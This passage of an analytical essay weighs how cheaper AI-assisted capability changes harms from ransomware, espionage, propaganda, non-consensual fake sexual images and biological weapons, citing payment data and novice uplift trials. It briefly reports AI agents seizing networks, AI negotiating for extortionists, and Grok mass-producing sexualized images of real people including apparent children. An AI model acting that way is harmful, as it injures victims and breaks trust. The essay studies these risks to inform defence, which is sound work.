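CL0P partly made up for this by demanding more. Coveware's *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023), published during the MOVEit extortion, estimated that the group might earn $75 million to $100 million from it. That could make MOVEit the most profitable of the five campaigns despite its low payment rate, but it averages $25,000 to $50,000 per affected organization. Coveware thinks the Accellion campaign earned tens of millions, and even $20 million from 100 organizations would average $200,000 each.

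These estimates are rough. In 2023 Coveware expected the MOVEit money to come from "a small handful" of victims, which is hard to reconcile with 50 to 75 payers. Coveware also sees only its own cases in detail, and companies that hire a professional negotiator may pay less often than companies that don't. If it had handled 30 of the Cleo cases and seen no payments, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. The fall from 25% to 2.5% is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but the true Cleo rate may be above zero.

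The type of data stolen explains part of the decline. Many MOVEit victims could work out what CL0P had taken, and the files from Cleo were not very sensitive. Neither explanation applies to the Oracle campaign, in which the data was often sensitive and victims generally couldn't tell what had been taken. Coveware says these conditions would have led to many payments in 2021, but the Oracle campaign, in 2025, was one of CL0P's lowest-earning campaigns.

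Coveware's explanation is that companies have learned how little they get for their money. A company that pays still has to notify regulators and the people whose data it lost, and those people can still sue. It also can't check that the attacker has deleted the files. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) describes a South African technology company, MIP Holdings, that paid a group called The Gentlemen to delete stolen data. The group later began listing MIP's clients on its website to extort them too. *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (Coveware, 2026) reports that the group's leaked internal chats included the names of several victims that had paid to keep their breaches secret.

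The exploit behind the Accellion campaign reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars, a tiny part of what the campaign earned, so cheaper discovery would hardly have affected CL0P's decision to go ahead. Cheaper discovery matters more now that the method earns so little. Suppose an exploit costs $300,000 and the rest of the campaign costs $200,000. At $325,000 per payment, the median in Coveware's cases at the end of 2025, the group needs two payers to make a profit. If the exploit costs $3,000, it needs only one, or about 0.3% of 300 victims.

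CL0P has certainly not given up. Coker reports that it claimed 48 attacks in the third quarter of 2026, after one in the second.

### Record numbers of victims, most of whom refuse

Other extortion groups have had a similar experience. Chainalysis' *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) puts ransom payments at $820 million in 2025, compared with $892 million in 2024, while the number of victims that groups claimed rose by 50%. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, expects the 2025 figure to rise as it identifies more payments, and its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million. If we compare the first estimates for each year, total payments barely changed, and attackers received about a third less per claimed victim.

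Claims kept rising in 2026. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted 2,830 listed victims in the third quarter, a record. The research company Comparitech counted 2,627, 61% more than a year earlier.

The share of ransomware victims who pay has fallen in every series, but by different amounts. Chainalysis's estimates, reported in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, show a fall from 79% in 2022 to 64% in 2024 and 29% in 2025. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026) gives a rate of about 23%, down from 85% in 2019. Among Coveware's clients, just over 20% of incidents ended in a payment in the third quarter of 2026. The levels are not comparable across sources, since Coveware's rate for mid-2023 was 34%, less than half of Chainalysis's estimate for that year.

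Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 organizations that had suffered an attack. If only victims whose data was encrypted paid, 27% of the whole sample did, which is close to the other recent estimates. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of the attacks, and 48% of those victims paid. That 48% is about the same as in earlier years and seems to contradict the evidence above, but it excludes victims whose data wasn't encrypted.

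Victims are much less willing to pay when the attacker has only copied their data than when their files are locked. The payment rate for data theft alone fell to 15% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Coveware's *Adverse Cyber Extortions Are More Common Than Commonly Advised* (2026). A company with locked files and no backups needs the decryption key, and can tell at once whether it works.

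For the same reason, a group that locks files can still make money from a single vulnerability. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that the extortion group Akira used one to attack record numbers of mid-sized companies in July and August 2025. The attacks were cheap to run and the demands relatively low, but victims paid more often than average. CL0P's results therefore show the limits of charging victims to keep stolen data private, and don't show that reaching more victims always earns so little.

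### Why attacks rise when fewer victims pay

Some of the increase in claimed attacks may not be real. Extortion groups exaggerate, and some list old victims or copy other groups' lists. Victims had confirmed only 247 (9%) of the 2,627 attacks that Comparitech counted, although many companies have reasons not to disclose an attack.

A fall in payments can also lengthen the lists by itself, because groups use the lists mainly to pressure victims who haven't paid. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and groups list only the victims who refuse to pay. If half the victims pay, the lists contain 500 names. If a quarter pay, they contain 750, which is 50% more from the same number of attacks. We therefore can't infer how much the number of attacks rose in 2025 from the 50% rise in claims.

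Attacking has also become cheaper, which is evidence of a real increase. Some criminals specialize in breaking into companies and selling the access to extortion groups. Chainalysis quotes Darkweb IQ figures in which the average price of this access fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. Darkweb IQ attributes the drop to automation, AI tools and a glut of stolen passwords, and says much of the cheap access is of limited use. Full control of a large company's network still sells at a premium.

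Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to sellers of access in 2025, less than 2% of what extortion groups received. The share of revenue that groups spend on access could be higher or lower, because some groups find their own way in and some buyers have other uses for the access. But if it is anywhere near 2%, making access free would hardly change whether an attack is worthwhile. Cheaper labour would matter more. According to Check Point Research, leaked chats from The Gentlemen, one of the three largest groups, showed a core team of about nine people using tools built with AI's help. One manager's budget at Conti had covered 81 people. The Gentlemen's core team understates the labour involved, because outside partners carry out many of the group's attacks, but Conti had such partners too.

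Pogorelec reports that 117 groups claimed at least one victim in the third quarter of 2026, up from 91 in the second, and that 42 of them had never claimed one before. The ten largest groups accounted for 49% of victims, down from 71% at the start of the year. Some of the new groups are probably existing criminals using new names, since police action and quarrels between groups often push people to move.

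A few very large payments may also attract people to a business that pays most of its members badly. The average payment among Coveware's clients rose 176% to $1.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, partly because of some very large payments for stolen data, according to Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026). The median that quarter was only about $150,000. Criminals who hear about the largest payments may overestimate how much they are likely to earn.

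Cheaper discovery of vulnerabilities doesn't seem to have contributed much to attacks before 2026. In the Sophos survey, 18% of victims traced the attack to an exploited vulnerability, down from 32% a year earlier. Half traced it to deceptive emails. Most of the attacks in the survey probably happened before the surge in discoveries that began in April, so next year's survey will be more informative.

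### What victims lose when attackers earn little

Victims bear most of the cost of an attack whether or not they pay, so a low payment rate reduces harm mainly by discouraging attacks.

Suppose 1,000 attacks each cause $1.5 million in disruption and repairs, and half the victims also pay a ransom of $500,000. Criminals receive $250 million and victims lose $1.75 billion. If the share of victims who pay then falls to 25% and the attacks continue as before, criminals' income halves, but victims' losses fall by only 7%, to about $1.63 billion.

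The drop in harm depends on how many criminals give up. Two possible estimates come from the elasticities that Draca and colleagues measured for thefts in London. If attackers respond to a lower payoff as thieves of consumer goods did, halving the payoff reduces attacks by 22% and victims' losses by 27%. If they respond as copper thieves did, attacks fall by 71% and losses by 74%. But if AI also halves the full cost of an attack, the lower cost roughly offsets the lower payoff, and criminals attack about as often as before for half the money.

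*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) compares what criminals earn with what their crimes cost everyone else. The network of hijacked computers that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners around $2.7 million. The world probably spent more than $1 billion that year to prevent spam, and a third of that spending is more than 100 times what the owners earned. For crimes that depend entirely on the internet, Anderson and colleagues thought the indirect costs and the cost of defence might be ten times the criminals' income.

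Recent figures for extortion give a similar ratio. Sophos puts the average cost of recovering from an attack at $1.7 million and the median ransom payment at $769,000. If 27% of victims pay that much, attackers receive about $207,000 per attack on average, and victims spend about eight times that on recovery. A median usually understates the average, but Coveware's figures for the third quarter of 2026 give almost the same result. One in five of its clients paid, at an average of $1.03 million, which is about $205,000 per attack.

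The largest losses can far exceed any ransom. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the ransom payments Chainalysis traced from all victims worldwide that year. The ratio of damage to ransom was far higher for WannaCry.

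People outside the attacked organization may suffer too. When the state of Berlin refused to pay a $2.3 million ransom in 2026, the attackers published 5.7 terabytes of data, including citizens' personal information. Paying might not have protected those citizens, because attackers often break their promises.

Criminals spend some of their income on the next attack, so refusing to pay also makes that attack harder to fund, a benefit the example leaves out. Coveware pointed out in 2023 that the expected proceeds of the MOVEit campaign exceeded Canada's annual budget for offensive cybersecurity. A group with that much money can buy another expensive zero-day. The benefit shrinks as exploits get cheaper, because even a group that earns very little can then afford the next one.

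### Whether AI makes it easier to get paid

An extortionist with ten million stolen files has to find the few that would frighten the victim. AI can do this search. Carlini and colleagues showed a model finding evidence of an affair in one employee's email. The security company Arete, quoted by Chainalysis, says some extortion groups have started to analyse stolen data to make more specific threats. Researchers have also seen groups experimenting with AI systems that negotiate with victims.

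A more frightening threat doesn't solve extortionists' main problem, which is that victims can't rely on them to keep their promises after being paid. Large companies have lawyers who will tell them this, but individuals often don't, and AI would make it cheap to write to thousands of patients or customers instead of one company. Each could pay only a small amount, and some would go to the police. The scheme could still be profitable if the messages cost almost nothing, and it would cause a lot of distress even if it weren't.

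AI could raise payments more by making it cheaper to encrypt victims' files. In 2023 Coveware observed that the methods that earn the most per victim are also the most expensive, because skilled people have to explore each network and take over its most important machines. CL0P avoided that work, so it could reach thousands of organizations, but it could charge them only for keeping their stolen data private. In the PaperCut campaign, AI agents took full control of some networks in minutes. A group with such agents might be able to attack as widely as CL0P and encrypt files as Akira does. Coveware already expects some groups to return to simpler forms of pressure because payments for stolen data have become unpredictable. Good backups would still protect many companies. In the Sophos survey, organizations restored their data from backups in 66% of the cases in which attackers had encrypted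 it.

Stealing cryptocurrency directly doesn't require the victim to decide to pay. In February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, nearly twice the known ransom payments for the whole year. The FBI blamed North Korea. The thieves got in through a developer at one of the exchange's software suppliers, so this was not a case of easy discovery.

Cryptocurrency thieves still have to launder what they steal in public, since anyone can follow the coins between addresses, and exchanges sometimes freeze them. This slows thieves down and costs them part of the proceeds, but it rarely gets the victim's money back. Stealing $1 million in cryptocurrency causes roughly $1 million in direct losses, while an extortionist who earns the same amount may cost victims $8 million. Cheaper discovery should increase thefts from smart contracts more than extortion, because finding the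 flaw is most of the work in those thefts, but extortion does more damage per dollar earned.

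## Harms that are not done for money

Extortionists have a reason to stop if they can't get paid. This limit doesn't apply to spies, propagandists, people who make fake sexual images, or the very few who want to kill on a large scale, because they aren't trying to collect a payment. For these groups, the effect of making a harmful capability easier to discover depends on how many people want the result and what other obstacles they face.

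### Espionage and sabotage

An intelligence agency chooses its targets based on what its government wants to know, such as another country's negotiating position or the names of a dissident's contacts. A rich state can already afford the break-ins that matter most to it, so a lower price may not much change whom it spies on. A poorer state may have wanted the same kinds of information for years but been unable to pay for the break-ins.

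Suppose two governments each want to watch the phones of 200 people. According to NSO Group's leaked 2016 price list, access cost $65,000 per phone, excluding the installation fee. At that price, a rich government can pay $13 million to watch all 200, and a government with $1 million can watch 15. If the price falls by 90%, the rich government saves $11.7 million but watches the same people, while the poorer one can watch 153 instead of 15.

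The rich government might also add people who weren't interesting enough to justify $65,000. They would be less useful to the agency than the first 200, but the intrusion would be just as bad for them.

Poorer states have also lacked skilled staff, and AI seems to be reducing that disadvantage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop's summary, the report shows that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. If a lone criminal can catch up, a small country's intelligence agency presumably can too. Anthropic had earlier analyzed 832 accounts it banned for hacking-related misuse, and concluded that the most dangerous attackers are now distinguished by how well they orchestrate AI, and no longer by their technical skill. But Anthropic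 can observe only its own users, so this evidence leaves out agencies that run downloaded models on their own computers and can't establish how many states have gained.

Sabotage is more likely than spying to provoke retaliation. In 2024, US agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into American energy, water and transport networks and were preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. The hackers hadn't used this access to cause damage, so a shortage of vulnerabilities wasn't holding them back. Cheaper discovery would let a state prepare to disrupt more networks, which would do little visible harm in peacetime but a great deal at once if a war began.

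Suppose a government values an act of sabotage at $100 million, expects a 50% chance that the victim will identify it, and thinks retaliation would cost it $1 billion. The expected cost of retaliation is $500 million, so the government holds back whether the exploit costs $1 million or nothing. If the chance of identification falls to 5%, the expected cost falls to $50 million, and it goes ahead.

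AI could therefore affect sabotage more by hiding the attacker than by finding vulnerabilities. Investigators have often treated technical skill as a sign that a state was responsible, and that sign becomes weaker when criminals have the same skill. But governments also identify attackers through intercepted messages and informants, and better code doesn't prevent that. A bigger worry may be that more states will be able to attack. Each one has to judge how far the damage will spread and how the victim will respond, and in the case of NotPetya, an experienced state badly misjudged the spread.

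### Propaganda and the demand for it

Propaganda works only if people pay attention to it. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, used this point to argue that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that a larger supply of misinformation spreads further only if the existing supply is too small or people want misinformation they can't find, and they saw no evidence of either. False stories were already cheap to produce and free to read, and most went unnoticed.

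The average internet user sees very little misinformation, and a small group of very active users sees most of it. These users stand out for their strong partisanship or low trust in institutions rather than for better access to misinformation. Conspiracy theories are available everywhere online but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which also suggests that demand matters more than supply.

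Simon and colleagues gave similar answers to the fears that AI would make misinformation more convincing or tailor it to each reader. Photoshop could already produce a convincing fake. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and wouldn't see the improved fakes, and journalists can use AI too. Reliable content is so much more common that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to outweigh it. AI makes tailored messages cheaper to write, but the propagandist still has to pay to reach each reader.

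In the terms used for software attacks, they were saying that the limiting factor was always attention, which AI doesn't increase, rather than discovery or exploit-building.

Events since then have mostly supported them. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and found that the large effects predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Propagandists did adopt the tools. Wack and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, studied a Russian-linked website that started using AI to write its articles. AI increased its output and range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found the new articles as persuasive as the old ones. The experiment doesn't show that more people visited the site.

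Other experiments show that AI-written falsehoods can influence people who do read them. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total. A misleading AI-written article influenced readers' reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. Warning people in advance about AI-generated information made them trust it less in general but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence, whereas correcting its claims afterwards did. These results answer the doubt about persuasion but not the one about demand, because the researchers made sure that everyone read the article.

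Showing a false story to more people can change far more votes than making it more persuasive. Suppose a country has five million voters, 1% of them see a false story, and it changes the vote of 1% of those who see it. The story changes 500 votes. If AI makes it twice as persuasive, it changes 1,000. If the propagandist finds a way to show the original story to half the voters, it changes 25,000 votes.

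A better objection to the demand argument is that AI may change how propaganda reaches people. Chatbots might befriend people and then mislead them, a possibility that Simon and colleagues set aside as speculative in 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that more than a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, that people increasingly used it to research political issues, and that models were becoming more persuasive. Someone who controlled a popular chatbot would have the audience that most propagandists lack, though anyone else would still have to get people to talk to a different chatbot.

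Simon and colleagues also conceded that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with many competing news outlets. Their argument is weaker for a country with few reliable sources, because a false story has less competition there.

The evidence from 2026 is thinner. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic caught state-sponsored groups using its models to spread propaganda. This confirms that governments want to produce more propaganda, which Simon and colleagues never disputed. Their argument is about the audience, and it still seems right for ordinary false posts produced in bulk.

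### Fake sexual images

Simon and colleagues warned that alarm about misinformation could distract people from other problems, including pornography made without the consent of the women it depicts. Their argument about demand doesn't apply to this pornography, because a fake sexual image can do harm without persuading anybody. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate needs only a photograph, a tool and a few people to send the result to. For many people, the main obstacle used to be a lack of the skill to make a convincing fake.

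The demand was visible by 2019, when the security company Deeptrace found that 96% of the AI-faked videos it counted online were pornographic. At the end of December 2025, the chatbot Grok made it very easy for users of the social network X to alter other people's photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes images of people in underwear and swimwear, and it doesn't separate out users' altered pictures of themselves. Even so, such numbers are hard to explain unless many people already wanted these images and had been put off by a little difficulty.

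The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds sexual images of children online and gets them removed, publishes the most regular figures. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the charity identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) gives the number of videos, and The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the number of reports the charity received that contained such material. A separate service, Report Remove, lets children in the UK ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives the number of requests in which the child believed the image was fake.

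| What the charity counted | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images and videos | about 7,000 in 2024 | 8,029 in 2025 |
| Videos alone | 13 in 2024 | 3,443 in 2025 |
| Reports containing AI-generated material | 193 in 2024 | 491 in 2025 |
| Children's reports of images they believed were fake | 397 in all of 2025 | 420 in the first half of 2026 |

The first two figures for 2024 are calculated from the published growth rates. They imply that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586, while videos went from almost none to thousands. Better tools for making video are a likely reason. AI-generated material grew by 14%, 154% or more than 26,000%, depending on the row, so none of these numbers measures how fast the problem grew.

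These figures all count what one charity detected. Its 491 reports were a tiny part of the 311,610 that it confirmed as containing or leading to child sexual abuse material in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*. Analysts recognize AI images partly by their obvious mistakes, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), so they will miss more of these images as the tools improve. The charity's figures may also overstate the number of children depicted, because some people make large sets of images of the same child, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

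The children's own reports are closer to a count of victims. If the pace of early 2026 continued, the year's total would be about 840, more than twice the 2025 total. Some of the reported images were fakes made with ordinary editing software rather than AI. The service was also becoming better known or easier to use. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* gives 1,894 submissions of all kinds in 2025, and both submissions and the cases the foundation acted on had grown by at least half in a year.

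Researchers have to survey the public to estimate prevalence. Umbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2% said that someone had made fake pornography of them. Thorn, a child-protection charity, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in 2025. About 6% said they had been targets of fake nudes, and 13% knew someone who had. These surveys miss victims who never found out, and they can't show a trend because each was done once. But they suggest that detection finds only a small share of cases. If only 1% of Britain's roughly four million people aged 13 to 17 had been targets, that would be 40,000 children, about a hundred times the number who reported a suspected fake in 2025.

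This evidence is weaker than the comparison between Kias and other cars, because no similar group of people went without the tools. But demand for the images was large, they are harmful as soon as someone shares them, and most people had lacked the skill to make them. Under those conditions, we would expect tools that made this easier to cause a rapid rise in harm, and the evidence is consistent with such a rise.

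### Biological weapons and hands-on skill

Very few actors want biological weapons, and those who do face very high barriers. Most terrorists have political aims that an uncontrollable epidemic wouldn't serve, and states that have built such weapons have had to consider retaliation and the risk of infecting their own people.

The usual example of a group that wanted mass casualties is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with a great deal of money and several trained scientists. It tried repeatedly to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, but its attacks with them are not known to have killed anyone. Its chemical attacks, using the nerve agent sarin, killed several people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

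Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which covers state programmes as well as Aum, explains such failures by arguing that much of the necessary skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and can't easily write it down. This skill is often spread across a team, so a programme also depends on good management and communication, both of which secrecy makes harder. On this view, an AI model that could explain everything in the scientific literature still couldn't give a novice the tacit skill they lack.

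Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, while diagnosing a new kind of failure can take years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need mainly the basic skills, and that many people already have them. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. All three work for SecureBio, which tries to prevent such attacks and has reason to stress the danger, but their distinction between basic and advanced skills is sound. The disagreement is about which skills an attacker needs, and Aum's failure can't settle it because the cult made so many different mistakes.

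Intent is also hard to observe. In one case from its September report, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more dangerous. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) notes that the company couldn't determine whether the research it had disrupted was legitimate, so these cases are weak evidence about how many people want to cause an epidemic.

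### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on work. The trial randomly split 153 people with little or no laboratory experience in half. One half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other half could use only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that modeled the main steps of producing a virus, using a harmless virus. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a participant belonged to.

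Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show an effect in either direction, but the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The expected success rates were about 40% with AI and 19% without it. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

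Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI got further through the procedures, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Yet participants in both groups said YouTube was the most useful resource.

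Either tacit knowledge or bad advice would explain this result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), went through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do at a computer, before starting work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 succeeded. According to the notebooks, only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% to 41%.

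The people who chose correctly may also have been more capable in general, so better advice wouldn't necessarily have brought the others up to 41%. But the models seem to have caused some of the failures that people had blamed on poor manual skill. The 2026 models tested in the reanalysis no longer made several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find a larger effect.

AI helps much more with written and computer-based tasks. AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure, compared with people using only the internet. The ratio of success rates is smaller. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written and computer-based biology tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance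 Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, reports that these novices were about four times as accurate with AI as without it.

Professional scientists seem to experience the same gap. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes research by Google and MIT that found scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. But Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* cites internal AISI studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. These studies are a reason not to rely too much on one trial, though without published success rates for a comparison group, we can't tell how much AI contributed to the novices' success.

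The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the newest trial, from November 2026, in which 20 novices had five hours to write a plan, half of them with the new model Beam and half with the existing model Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The trial can't measure how much either model helps, because nobody worked without one, and ten people per group is too few to compare the two models. But even with a recent model, most of these novices didn't write a useful plan in the time they had.

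Almost all of this evidence is about novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, argues that organized groups can get more capability than novices from the same information by pooling their skills and equipment. States may gain relatively less because they are already capable, but a small improvement to a large programme could matter more than a big improvement for a beginner. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes an analysis that concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, while a state mostly has to be deterred.

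### When one success could be catastrophic

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned whether it is enough that few people want to do harm, though this is reassuring for most crimes. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, he imagined that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from ordinary materials, in which case a few of the world's billions of people would have used them.

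Bostrom called these few the "apocalyptic residual", people who would cause enormous destruction even if doing so greatly harmed them. His argument requires only that at least one such person exists, that the technology is easy enough for them to use, and that governments can't reliably stop them. He considered far-reaching surveillance as a possible response but acknowledged that it could make tyranny more likely.

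The difficulty of becoming a capable biologist has probably protected us from people who want to kill millions. It takes years of training and cooperation with colleagues, and few people who manage that want to destroy the world. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). This is an objection to the idea that cheaper discovery will lead to more mass killing, but it depends on ability requiring those years, which AI might change.

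Another objection is that no black ball may exist, at least in biology. The philosopher David Thorstad, in his blog series *Exaggerating the risks*, doubts that a pathogen could threaten humanity as a whole, and asks for much stronger evidence than the usual arguments provide. This is a good reply to claims about extinction, but it matters less here, because an attack that killed a million people would be among the worst crimes in history even though it fell far short of extinction.

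In *Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modelled an attack as a series of steps that an attacker must complete. When there are many difficult steps, an attack is most likely to come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. If one step is much harder than the others, most attackers who fail will fail at that step. AI advice that doesn't make it easier would then add little danger.

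Even if few people intend mass harm, expected deaths can rise sharply when each attempt becomes more likely to succeed. Suppose ten people a year try to cause a mass-casualty epidemic, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and a success kills one million people. The expected toll is 10 × 1/100,000 × 1,000,000, or 100 deaths a year. If AI raises the chance of success to 1 in 1,000 and the number of people trying stays at ten, the expected toll rises to 10,000 deaths a year.

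The inputs here are all guesses, because nobody knows how many people try, what their chances of success were before AI, what they are now, or how many people would die. The number of attempts matters as much as the chance of success, so if only one person tried each year, both tolls would be a tenth as large. Only the increase in the chance of success has any experimental evidence behind it, and a hundredfold increase is far more than any trial has found. Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.4-fold increase for a single typical task. If an attack required five such tasks and AI helped equally with each, the chance of completing all five would be about 5.4 times as high.

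| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected deaths a year | Chance of at least one success in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 1.4 times higher | 140 | 0.7% |
| 5.4 times higher | 540 | 2.7% |
| 100 times higher (1 in 1,000) | 10,000 | 39% |

Forecasters have also tried to link laboratory skill to risk. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Before seeing the results of Hong and colleagues' trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, about five times the true figure, and virologists were the furthest off.

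The same forecasters put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak (at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage) in 2028 at 0.3%. They raised this to 0.7% when asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. So they expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to roughly double the risk. The risk probably rose less than the success rate partly because it includes accidents, which happen to skilled people with no wish to harm anyone. In the first survey, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, while another quarter put it at least 200 times higher, at 1% or more.

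Experience can't narrow that range quickly. Even at a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the worked example gives a 61% chance that 50 years would pass without a successful attack. A few years without one after capable AI arrives would therefore be almost no evidence that the danger had stayed low. By contrast, so many people make fake sexual images that the effect of a change in the tools can show up within days.

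## When defenders find the same weaknesses first

Software makers and volunteers can use AI to find vulnerabilities too, and every one they fix is one fewer for attackers to exploit. Cheaper discovery could therefore reduce harm even if it also helps attackers. The outcome depends on who finds each vulnerability first and how quickly the fix reaches the machines that need it.

### Whether looking for flaws is worthwhile

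Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) challenged the assumption, then held by most people in computer security, that finding flaws made everyone safer. Publishing a fix reveals the flaw to every attacker, and many owners take months to install the fix. If no attacker would have found the flaw otherwise, publishing the fix only leads to attacks.

In Rescorla's model, disclosure reduces the expected cost of break-ins only if:

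*p* × (*C*ₛ + *C*ₚ) > *C*ₚ

Here *p* is the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw, *C*ₚ is the cost of attacks after it becomes public, and *C*ₛ is the cost of attacks while only a few attackers know about it. If public attacks would cost $10 million and secret ones $5 million, disclosure would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 67%. If owners installed fixes faster and public attacks cost only $1 million, *p* would only need to be above 17%. Rescorla therefore recommended more effort to speed up patching.

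To estimate *p*, Rescorla asked whether researchers were using up the supply of flaws. Two people searching the same program will probably find the same flaws if few are left, but probably not if the supply is practically endless. He studied 1,391 vulnerabilities in widely used programs and found no clear sign that discovery slowed as programs aged. On the most favourable reading of the data, half of a program's flaws came to light in about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no depletion. He concluded only that the evidence didn't show that finding and publishing flaws was worth the effort, not that it did harm.

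Ozment and Schechter replied with better data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). Rescorla's database often had the wrong date for when a flaw entered a program, so they traced each flaw through the source code of OpenBSD, whose developers make security a priority. Over seven and a half years, people reported 87 flaws that had been there from the start. Reports fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The flaws were being depleted, but slowly, since half of those reported took at least 2.6 years to be reported.

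Ozment and Schechter's statistical model implied that people had found about 68% of the original flaws, leaving roughly 40 unfound. That estimate covers only flaws that people would eventually have found with the methods of the time. The twenty-seven-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found was in the code for most of the study period, but nobody reported it. Ozment and Schechter also couldn't measure how hard people were looking, so some of the decline in reports might reflect waning interest.

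*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure, but the new code was not necessarily better than the old.

### How often two people find the same flaw

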